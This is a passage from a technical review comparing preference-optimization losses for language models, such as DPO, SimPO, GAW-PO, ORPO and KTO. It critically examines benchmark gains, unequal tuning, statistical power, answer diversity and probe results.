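| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 48.8% | 49.1% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2; the raw win rates have standard deviations of about 1.6 points. None of the four gains is convincing on its own, though all are in the same direction. The raw win rate on the Llama base model rose by 7 points, but the answers also became about 50% longer.

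Yoon and colleagues tuned the two methods unequally, searching three values of beta and six of the target margin for ConfPO but retraining SimPO at its published settings. However, they also plotted runs with various settings against distance from the starting model, and ConfPO's curve lay above SimPO's on both base models. The choice of threshold mattered little, since a fixed cut-off of 0.6 and the geometric mean both scored within 2 points of the ordinary average and no worse than SimPO.

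Applying the same mask to DPO raised the win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% on the Mistral base model and from 25.4% to 29.4% on the Llama base model. These gains are larger but harder to interpret, because the DPO models were released checkpoints from another project. This version also sums the kept log-ratios without rescaling them, so the mask both selects tokens and shrinks the margin.

### GAW-PO, from gradients to a penalty

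GAW-PO (gradient-aligned weighting) weights rejected tokens by how much lowering each one's probability would also lower the probability of the chosen response. By the earlier formula, DPO changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $\|v_w\|^2-v_w\cdot v_l$, where the rejected gradient $v_l$ is the sum of its tokens' gradients $g_t$. Each rejected token therefore contributes $v_w\cdot g_t$ to the subtracted term, and a weight can shrink the harmful contributions.

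Dutulescu and colleagues compute the weights once, before training:

1. They attach a small adapter to the frozen starting model and take all gradients with respect to its 160 million parameters, because gradients over the full 7 billion would cost too much.
2. For each chosen response, they add up the token gradients after dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Otherwise a few surprising tokens would determine the direction.
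3. They average these directions over the whole dataset to get a general one.
4. For every rejected token, they take the inner product of its gradient with the pair's own direction and with the general one, and keep the larger as the score $s_t$.
5. They divide by the largest absolute score in that response and set $w_t=\sigma\big(-s_t/\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|\big)$.

Training then uses ordinary DPO on the full model, with a weight of $w_t$ on the rejected tokens and 1 on the chosen ones. The fourth step doesn't require storing a gradient for each token, because forward-mode differentiation computes the inner product of every token's gradient with one direction in a single pass over the response. The preparation took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, and later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

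In the worked pair, $\|v_w\|^2$ was 4 and $v_w\cdot v_l$ was 5, so DPO changed the chosen log-probability by −1. Suppose the 5 comes from three rejected tokens that contribute 6, 1 and −2. With these contributions as scores, GAW-PO gives the tokens weights of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.58. The side effect shrinks from 5 to 0.9, and the chosen log-probability changes by +3.1. But a uniform weight of 0.44, the average of the three, already makes the change +1.8.

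Every token weight in GAW-PO lies between 0.27 and 0.73, because the scaled score lies between −1 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues write that conflicting tokens get weights close to 1, but their formula cannot produce such weights. GAW-PO penalises all rejected tokens much less than DPO does, and it also penalises some of them less than others.

In a comparison of GAW-PO, TIS-DPO and DPO, Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, all with answers that a program can check. With beta at 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, TIS-DPO 41.34 and DPO 41.02. GAW-PO scored highest on eight benchmarks but was 3.5 points below DPO on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

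That comparison favours GAW-PO, because its learning rate was five times DPO's. When both methods used the higher rate, they behaved similarly at large betas. DPO performed best at a beta of about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, whereas GAW-PO kept improving as beta fell and reached 47.82, above every DPO run in that sweep. When beta is that small, the gradient weight hardly shrinks as the margin grows, so DPO keeps suppressing rejected responses at almost full strength. A lower learning rate might have made small betas usable for DPO too.

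Two controls at a beta of 0.002 separate the effect of reducing the penalty on rejected tokens from the effect of how that penalty is distributed among them. One gives every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, and the other draws each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
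| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 | 45.1 |
| Uniform | 45.7 | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 43.5 |

The uniform control is DPO with a response-level weight ratio of about 2, not a token-level method, yet it prevents the collapse on its own. Much of GAW-PO's robustness to small betas therefore comes from the same kind of change as DPOP's penalty or an added likelihood term. The experiments do not include either of those at a small beta.

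The alignment scores raise the average by 2.1 points over uniform weights, and more than half of that gain comes from HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The HumanEval+ gain looks fragile. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the general direction with two cluster averages, the score fell to 63.0, close to the uniform control, but with four or eight clusters it returned to 75.6. A gain from better credit assignment would be unlikely to vary this much with the number of clusters. Some runs may have stopped producing formatting that the scoring program relies on. Without HumanEval+, the lead over uniform weights is 1.0 point, with gains on reasoning and the other coding tests and almost none in mathematics.

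The example weights, at least, look sensible. A code marker gets a high weight in one rejected answer, where it breaks an instruction to return only data, but a low weight in an answer to a prompt without that instruction. AAO (Ambiguity Awareness Optimization) cannot make this distinction by itself because it compares tokens by their context-free embeddings.

### A separate axis, with small measured gains

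Taxonomies of whole-response losses have no category for methods that give tokens different weights. They classify a loss by how it uses two totals, one for each response, but two token-weighted losses can have the same score, ranking type (pairwise or pointwise) and beta while emphasizing different tokens.

The random controls are the best evidence for treating the pattern of weights as a separate axis. Random weights scored 1.3 points below uniform ones in the GAW-PO experiment, and a random mask scored 3 to 4 points below SimPO in the ConfPO experiments. Changing the pattern alone changed the trained model, even when the pattern contained no information. Random weights are also easier to beat than uniform ones, so uniform weights with the same average are the better control.

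There is little evidence that informative weights do better than that control. On judged chat, the comparison closest to that control is ConfPO against SimPO, where the gains were at most 2.1 points after unequal tuning. On tasks with checkable answers, Dutulescu and colleagues ran earlier token-weighting methods with mostly published settings. Compared with DPO, TIS-DPO gained 0.3 points, TI-DPO lost 0.1 and AAO lost 0.5. Only GAW-PO has shown a larger gain on such tasks, on one model and one dataset.

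## Do the variants differ when they are tuned alike?

Many of the studies described so far tuned a new method more carefully than its rivals, which makes small gains hard to interpret. Two recent studies ran many losses through one pipeline instead. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses separately but trained a single model for each setting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained twenty losses with five random seeds each but left them at default settings. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data.)

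### Eight losses, tuned separately

In each setup, training started from the same fine-tuned model for all eight losses. For the chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat for one epoch and then trained it for one epoch on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For most losses, they tried at least six betas and three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They used ORPO and ASFT in the two-stage form with an added beta. One run took three to six hours on eight GPUs, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

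DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise. The table shows the average result for the four losses in each group, with every loss at its best setting. The UltraFeedback rows use length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics rows use the average over six benchmarks. The gaps are differences between the unrounded averages.

| Setup | Fine-tuned model | Pairwise average | Pointwise average | Gap |
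|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 35.6% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 5.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 10.3% | 27.7% | 22.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 22.2% | 29.7% | 28.8% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 24.0% | 32.3% | 30.8% | 1.5 |

On TL;DR, the pairwise and pointwise groups score almost the same, and a pointwise loss, APO-Zero, has the highest score at 92.6%. The test used 500 posts, so a score near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Only ASFT, at 87.2%, is well below the others.

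On UltraFeedback, the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses grows from 0.49 points with the 3-billion-parameter model to 5.13 with the 8-billion one. Some growth is expected because the larger model gains more from any preference training. But the gap also grows relative to those gains. The pairwise losses improved on the fine-tuned model by 9% more than the pointwise ones at the smaller size and by 42% more at the larger.

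Pairwise losses still have some advantage at 3 billion parameters. All four beat all four pointwise losses on Arena-Hard, by an average of 1.4 points, and on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, by 1.5 points. The best Arena-Hard score was only 6.8%.

With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks, though the margin varied a lot. SimPO led Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by nearly 10 on Arena-Hard.

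In mathematics, where a program can check the answers, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, every pairwise loss had a higher average than every pointwise loss. Most of that gap came from two sets of competition problems, MATH500 and AMC23. On the easier GSM8K problems, Cal-DPO scored highest.

### Changing only the ranking type

The losses in the two groups differ in more than ranking type, so comparing losses that use the same score is more informative. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO reached 28.3% and ASFT 20.8% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but with the 3-billion-parameter model they reached 10.7% and 10.6%.

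Gorbatovski and colleagues made two more such comparisons on mathematics, using the AlphaPO and forward-KL scores described earlier. They put each score into a pairwise logistic loss and into a pointwise loss with separate logistic terms. Each cell below gives the pairwise result, then the pointwise one.

| Score | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.7%, 29.0% | 32.8%, 30.8% |
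| AlphaPO | 29.5%, 29.2% | 31.6%, 29.2% |
| Forward KL | 26.7%, 26.4% | 28.4%, 27.5% |

The pairwise version does better in all six comparisons, by well under a point at 7 billion parameters and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14 billion. These comparisons are better evidence than the group averages that ranking type matters, because nothing else in the formula changes.

The forward-KL results also count against the claim that the score is secondary. Replacing DPO's log-ratio with the forward-KL score lowers performance by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 4.4 on the larger. With the forward-KL score, switching from pairwise to pointwise lowers it by less than 1 point. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched fewer learning rates for forward KL, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the choice of score seems secondary only among scores that work well.

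### What the permutation test can show

To test the difference between the groups, Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated how often splitting the eight scores into two groups of four would give a gap at least as large as the real one. Only 70 such splits exist, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014. The p-value equals this minimum whenever the four pairwise losses take the top four places, regardless of the size of their lead.

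At 8 billion parameters, the p-value was 0.014 on all four measures: the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates, Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench, in which another model grades answers in short conversations. All four results come from the same eight models, so they aren't independent confirmations. With four tests at each of two model sizes, a standard correction for eight tests would require a p-value of about 0.006, which this test can't produce.

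The test also treats the losses as unrelated, but some are very similar. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO scored 23.15%, 23.21% and 23.19% on the 8-billion-parameter model. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so three unrelated models would rarely agree this closely. All three losses use log-ratios, had the same best learning rate, and are nearly linear at their tuned betas during early training. Training may therefore have produced almost the same model three times. If each group contained only two independent results, the four results could be split evenly in only six ways, and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.17.

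### Which data chose the settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues picked each loss's best setting by its AlpacaEval 2 score and then reported that same score. This inflates the results, because the winning setting won partly by luck. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used a cleaner procedure, choosing DPO's settings on held-out UltraFeedback prompts without looking at AlpacaEval scores.

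Luck in choosing the best settings probably doesn't explain the gap between the pairwise and pointwise losses. Choosing the best-scoring setting inflates both groups' scores, and should help the pointwise losses slightly more, because each was tried with 24 to 36 settings, against 7 to 24 for each pairwise loss. (SimPO had the fewest, with a single learning rate.) Averaging each loss's three best settings reduces the role of luck and still leaves a gap of 4.5 points. The pairwise losses also led by 4.9 points on Arena-Hard, which apparently wasn't used to choose the settings.

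The range of the hyperparameter search is a bigger concern. At 8 billion parameters, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. In mathematics at 14 billion parameters, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate and the lowest beta. A wider search might have helped these pointwise losses at the sizes where they trail, though it might have helped some pairwise losses too.

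None of the reported error estimates includes variation between training runs. On the chat benchmarks, the standard errors reflect only the sampling of questions. Gorbatovski and colleagues average the mathematics results over four seeds, but they list the seeds with the settings for generating answers, so the seeds probably changed only the sampled answers.

Training noise is still unlikely to explain the whole 5-point gap. If a new seed typically moved each model's score by 2 points, the difference between two averages of four scores would typically move by about 1.4 points. But noise of that size could easily explain gaps of 0.5 points, and perhaps the 1.5-point gap in mathematics.

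### Twenty variants at default settings

Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model on preference pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. The main measure was the share of 1,319 held-out GSM8K problems that the trained model solved. All methods used the same codebase, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and each run took 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU.

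DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average, and no variant did significantly better after a correction for 19 comparisons. ORPO came closest with 53.9%, followed by DPOP with 53.6%. Only SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that research on loss functions is misdirected, and estimates that the loss function changes the score by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the training paradigm and about 50 for model size.

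SimPO's low score probably reflects its settings. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a target margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. At these values, a pair's weight falls to half its maximum only when the chosen response's average token probability is about 148 times the rejected one's, so the weights rarely fall much during training. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen models, the best beta was 20, 200 times Li's value. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which proposes a replacement with a single setting, also describes SimPO's beta and $\gamma$ as difficult to set.

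### What five seeds can detect

The DPO result is 49.76 ± 2.27. The 2.27 is a standard deviation across seeds, because using it as one reproduces the effect size that Li reports for ORPO. If a variant's scores vary as much as DPO's, the standard error of the difference between two averages of five is

$$2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx1.44$$

With so few runs and a corrected threshold of 0.0026, the difference must be at least about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to be significant. ORPO's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.60, but its difference from DPO must still be about 6 points because of the variation in DPO's scores.

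A variant would need a true advantage of about 7.5 points to have an 80% chance of passing this test. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. The power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is only about 20%, even without the correction.

The lack of a significant winner doesn't show that the losses are equal. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points. To show that two losses are practically equal, researchers would have to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the whole interval lies within it.

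At default settings, the variants probably perform differently, even with SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest scorers, left out. In the same results, the variance of the remaining 18 averages is about five times what seed noise alone would produce, far more than chance would explain. Five seeds are too few, though, to identify which of these losses beat DPO.

The high ranks of ORPO and DPOP also look systematic, since both losses can give the chosen response extra weight. In a separate comparison at the same model size, plain fine-tuning on GSM8K's own solutions reached 54.4%, against 49.1% for DPO. Imitating correct solutions seems to help this small model, and ORPO and DPOP probably benefit from that.

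All of these calculations depend on results from different seeds, and those results are doubtful. Li discovered a bug that kept the seed from changing the order of the training data. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final loss was identical to the last byte across all five seeds. Yet every variant's accuracy varied across seeds, even though identical models should score the same when they always choose the most likely next token.

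After fixing the bug, Li trained DPO with three new seeds, and the scores ranged only from 48.2% to 49.6%. If this is the true variation between seeds, a repeat of the full comparison could detect much smaller differences.

### Rankings that change with size

Li also compared fine-tuning and four preference losses at several model sizes. The strict scoring rule requires an answer in the expected format. The lenient rule allows the number to appear in more places.

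| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO rises from last place to first under strict scoring but is only fourth of five under lenient scoring. Formatting therefore explains much of its rise. DPO's rise from fourth place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion is more convincing, because DPO leads clearly under lenient scoring. The results at 3 billion parameters mostly measure formatting, since the untrained model of that size solved 62.9% of the problems under lenient scoring and 10.7% under strict scoring.

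The 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA, while the smaller models in the table had all their parameters trained. The two approaches gave similar results in a check at 3 billion parameters, so LoRA is probably not the main cause of the changes in ranking.

The fixed settings are a more likely cause, since Li used the same learning rate and beta at every size. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, used a dense grid and found that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size. The same setting may suit one loss at 1.5 billion parameters and another at 7 billion, and the ranking would then change even if the losses kept the same order when tuned.

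Outside GSM8K, the methods were nearly tied. At 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning, three preference losses and a reinforcement learning method scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder benchmark. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. We can learn little about the losses from that tie, because the training barely affected these abilities.

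### Where the two comparisons meet

SimPO ranks near the top in one study and at the bottom in the other, and the difference in beta can largely explain this. The studies' findings on the pairwise advantage are easier to reconcile. In the 20-variant comparison, the pointwise losses KTO and Cal-DPO scored 50.5% and 52.2%, about the same as the pairwise losses DPO (49.8%) and IPO (52.4%). This fits the small gap that Gorbatovski and colleagues found at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, Li tested only one pointwise loss, KTO. It scored below all three pairwise losses under strict scoring but above SimPO under lenient scoring.

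Neither study found a loss that clearly beats DPO. In the tuned comparison at 8 billion parameters, ORPO led DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, less than two standard errors of the difference. In a smaller experiment, IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO on two tasks that involved writing Amazon reviews (*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, 2026), though the paper describes this comparison as preliminary.

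The strongest contrary evidence is RainbowPO's 8-point lead over a retuned DPO. It comes from a single model, but tuning alone probably can't explain a gap that large. RainbowPO also combines three changes to the loss, whereas most of the variants in the two controlled studies make only one or two. Sun and colleagues' two reward-aware losses also gave very different results, although they differ only in their distance measure. The choice of loss can evidently make a considerable difference, though it's easier to do worse than DPO than to do better.

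### Loss, data and model size on one benchmark

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, instead kept DPO and its settings fixed and changed the preference data, using five public datasets and eight fine-tuned models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 14 benchmarks was 50.1% before DPO and between 50.2% and 54.0% afterwards, depending on the dataset. The gap between the best and worst datasets ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 points across the eight models.

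Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They selected pairs by task, prompt quality, and whether a separate reward model agreed with the preference. UltraMix raised the Llama average to 56.0% with 30% fewer pairs than the best of the original datasets. That average may be slightly optimistic, because they revised the mixture after an earlier version did poorly on some of the same benchmarks.

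A point on this average isn't equivalent to a point on AlpacaEval 2, so we can't compare the effects of data and loss directly. But all three studies report GSM8K scores, and the table shows the lowest and highest for the datasets and losses.

| What changes | Source | Model | GSM8K scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, all with DPO | Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4% to 82.0% | 5.6 |
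| Five datasets, all with DPO | Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.9% to 77.3% | 5.5 |
| Eight tuned losses | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% to 83.0% | 4.1 |
| Eight tuned losses | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.9% to 87.6% | 3.8 |
| Four losses at default settings | Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.2% to 85.8% | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning or DPO | Li | Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.4% or 83.9% | 7.4 |
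| DPO or online reinforcement learning | Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.1% or 58.0% | 8.9 |
| Model size, with tuned DPO | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7B or 14B | 83.0% or 87.3% | 4.4 |
| Model size, with DPO | Li | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B or 7B | 34.0% or 83.9% | 49.9 |

On this benchmark, the choice among the losses matters almost as much as the choice among the five datasets, and about as much as doubling the model from 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 50-point effect of scale comes from comparing models whose sizes differ by a factor of 14, and most of it was there before any of this training, since the two starting models already scored 19.6% and 75.8%.

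The estimate that the choice of loss makes a 1-point difference is too low even for the results it is based on. At 7 billion parameters, the four preference losses improved on the starting model by 4.4 to 10.0 points, so the best loss gained more than twice as much as the worst.

Data can have a larger effect when a dataset covers the skill that a benchmark tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval coding scores ranged from 59.2% to 70.7% across the five datasets, and the all-code dataset scored highest. UltraMix also widens the range on GSM8K, where it brought Qwen 2.5 7B to 82.7%, almost 11 points above the weakest dataset.

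The dataset comparison has the same weakness as the untuned comparison of losses. Djuhera and colleagues used one set of training settings for every dataset, but Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings don't transfer from one dataset to another. Some of the apparent effect of data may therefore come from tuning.

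## Differences that benchmark averages do not show

Two models with the same win rate can still differ in how far training moved them from their starting point or in how varied their answers are. Few studies measure such differences between losses, and most of those that do use one fixed setting for each method.

### Distance from the reference policy

In their sweep over betas and learning rates, Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured each model's KL divergence from the reference policy. For each beta, they kept the best learning rate and plotted win rate against KL divergence. A loss is more efficient if it reaches the same win rate at a smaller divergence.

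The curves show no clear winner in this sense. In both 3-billion-parameter setups, pairwise and pointwise losses performed similarly. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise curves rose higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers treated the curves as a side diagnostic and did not test for differences in distance at equal win rates.

The gradient weights partly predict this similarity. All five log-ratio losses in the comparison start with equal weights on the two responses, so their first steps go in nearly the same direction. Their training paths can separate only later, as the weights change.

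At large betas, log-ratio losses stay close to the reference policy, whereas ORPO and ASFT still move some distance from it. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of an explicit constraint towards that policy in ORPO and ASFT, but they do not test this explanation.

In DPO, every log-ratio starts at zero, so with a beta of 20, the gradient weight falls to a tenth of its starting value once the margin reaches 0.15. ORPO's initial margin depends on the starting model. In the worked example, the chosen and rejected responses have 100 tokens each and start with log-probabilities of −120 and −100, so the log-odds margin starts at −0.30. With a beta of 20, ORPO's logistic factor starts at 0.998 and stays above one half until the two log-probabilities are equal. Their difference must change by 20 to reach that point, and raising beta does not reduce the change required.

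SimPO should behave the same way, since its margin also depends on the starting model's ranking. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that a high beta restrained DPO more than SimPO.

### How much a bad setting costs

The table compares each loss's best score, which comes from a single setting, with the average score of its second- and third-best settings. That average is calculated from the top-three averages that Gorbatovski and colleagues report. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

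| Loss | Best setting | Average of the next two |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| IPO | 28.2% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 27.7% | 26.7% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| APO-Zero | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| ASFT | 20.8% | 20.0% |

ORPO drops from first place to fourth. A developer who can do only a few runs might therefore do better with DPO, even though ORPO's best result is higher.

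Losses with a reference policy generally tolerated poor settings better than losses without one, and Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the reference policy. The gradient weights partly support this explanation, because DPO's weight shrinks as the model moves the two responses in a pair apart, whichever response the model favoured at the start.

They did not test this explanation either, and the comparison cannot isolate it because the five losses with a reference policy all sum log-probabilities, while the three without one all average them over tokens. Length normalisation could therefore be responsible instead. Training DPO without its reference policy, or SimPO with one, over the same grid would separate the two effects.

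This study tuned the methods more equally than the others in this section, but measuring sensitivity also requires comparable ranges. DPO's largest beta was 100 times its smallest and ORPO's was 40 times its smallest, while SimPO had only one learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model. A loss looks more fragile if the grid extends further beyond its best setting. A reference policy also gives limited protection, since DPO collapsed at a small beta in the experiments by Dutulescu and colleagues.

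### From Reddit posts to news articles

A model may do well on prompts like those in its training data and badly on others. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared DPO, KTO and ORPO with supervised fine-tuning and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each response with others the model wrote for the same prompt.

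They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on three tasks, each with a shift in subject:

- summarising, from Reddit posts to news articles
- answering questions, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum
- refusing harmful requests, from cybercrime to violence

The summarising task showed the largest differences. When Llama was trained only on Reddit data, the DPO model beat the reference summaries 89.9% of the time on Reddit posts but 58.1% on news, a gap of 31.8 points. The gap was 25.7 points for ORPO and 38.0 for KTO trained without prior fine-tuning, but 3.8 for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods that train on fixed data specialise too much in it.

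But the gap is a poor measure of transfer, because it grows whenever a model improves more on the training domain than on the new one. GRPO's win rate on news was 58.8%, nearly the same as DPO's, but DPO did 27 points better on Reddit.

The win rate on news also depended on whether supervised fine-tuning on Reddit came first, differing by 10 to 20 points for each of DPO, KTO and ORPO. The two DPO models had win rates of 58.1% and 38.3%.

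The researchers suggest that training on fixed pairs keeps strengthening whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, while reinforcement learning uses new responses from the model. They did not test this explanation, for example by training DPO on new responses. The gradient weights provide no evidence either way, because DPO's formula is the same wherever its pairs come from.

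Judging by the weights, ORPO should behave much like supervised fine-tuning in this study. The preference term had a strength of only 0.1, so when the two responses are equally long and both have an average token probability of 0.35, the chosen response gets 14 times the weight of the rejected one. One ORPO model fits this well, with 61.0% on Reddit and 35.3% on news, against 59.6% and 36.1% for supervised fine-tuning. The other fits less well, with 47.6% on news.

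Differences between DPO and KTO are hard to attribute to their losses. Both used a beta of 0.1, but DPO's learning rate was 12.5 times KTO's, and Karouzos and colleagues report no search over either setting.

The same problem affects their most striking safety result. After they fine-tuned OLMo on safe answers written by a larger model, 95.6% of its responses to prompts about violence were safe. Further training with DPO on such data lowered this to 63.1%, while the KTO and ORPO models stayed above 95%. Likelihood displacement could explain DPO's drop, and ORPO weights chosen responses heavily, which should make such a drop less likely. But KTO, like DPO, starts with equal weights on chosen and rejected responses, so its low learning rate may have prevented a drop. On Llama, the DPO model also stayed above 95%.

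On the question-answering task, the gaps between forums were small, partly because the judge accepted engineering-style answers to cooking questions. With a judge instructed to penalise that style, the win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

### How varied the answers are

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries from the Llama models for each of 500 news articles. They measured semantic diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings, so a value near zero means the summaries have almost the same content.

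| Training data | Fine-tuning only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on both, preferences from Reddit | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning on news, preferences from Reddit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News summaries by a larger model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

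In the first two rows, DPO has the least varied summaries of the three direct alignment algorithms. The squeezing effect predicts some narrowing, and ORPO's larger weight on the chosen response should limit that narrowing. But the weights do not predict the large difference between DPO and KTO, which the difference in learning rates might explain. The researchers did not measure squeezing or compare the methods at equal learning rates.

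DPO barely changed the model in the third row, raising its win rate on Reddit only from 66.2% to 67.8%. We would expect near-identical diversity if the preference stage did very little, so this row is weak evidence that the losses are alike.

In the last row, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote new summaries of the news articles, and the training pairs marked these as preferred over the original summaries. Supervised fine-tuning alone collapsed diversity, so a preference loss was not required. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed one template, which opens with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries. The 70-billion-parameter model used the template at almost the same rate as the DPO model.

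The win rates did not reflect this. With the new summaries, the three direct alignment algorithms had win rates between 78.5% and 83.0% on news, and fine-tuning alone had 83.4%, all among the highest in the study.

Karouzos and colleagues did test an explanation here, though it concerned the data and not the loss. They had the larger model summarize Reddit posts instead of news articles. DPO trained on the Reddit summaries had a win rate of 62.9% on news, compared with 78.5% when trained on the news summaries, so most of the benefit came from training on news text.

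They also say that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. This is true in the last row, but PPO has the lowest diversity in the first row.

### Inside the trained models

The remaining comparison is of the models' internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of UltraFeedback, using DPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, all with LoRA.

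They mainly used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations which response is the chosen one. High accuracy means the information is easy to read from that layer, but the model may not use it. The table gives each model's MT-Bench score out of 10, then the probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.33, 84.4% | 7.35, 89.0% | 4.84, 76.6% |
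| DPO | 6.45, 80.3% | 7.39, 84.7% | 4.70, 76.7% |
| SimPO | 6.62, 84.6% | 7.33, 89.1% | 4.59, 76.6% |
| KTO | 6.31, 95.8% | 7.28, 97.0% | 4.70, 92.2% |
| ORPO | 2.12, 78.6% | 5.41, 85.4% | 4.70, 76.9% |

DPO, SimPO and KTO have nearly the same MT-Bench score on Qwen, but their probe accuracies differ by up to 12 points. Probe accuracy also does not predict quality. DPO and ORPO both lowered probe accuracy by about 4 points on Qwen, yet the MT-Bench score stayed the same with DPO and fell by almost 2 points with ORPO.

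Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's high accuracy to a heavier penalty on bad answers. That cannot be right for these runs, because the researchers set both of KTO's $\lambda$s to 1. One would not have predicted the result from the gradient weights, since with this setting KTO and DPO each start out weighting good and bad answers equally on paired data.

The probe data may be part of the reason. KTO used a version of UltraFeedback with separately labelled answers, and the probes apparently used each method's own version. Good and bad answers might be easier to separate in KTO's version for reasons unrelated to training. The data cannot explain every difference between methods, because GRPO and PPO used the same version, yet on Llama GRPO's probe reached 94.6% and PPO's only 84.7%.

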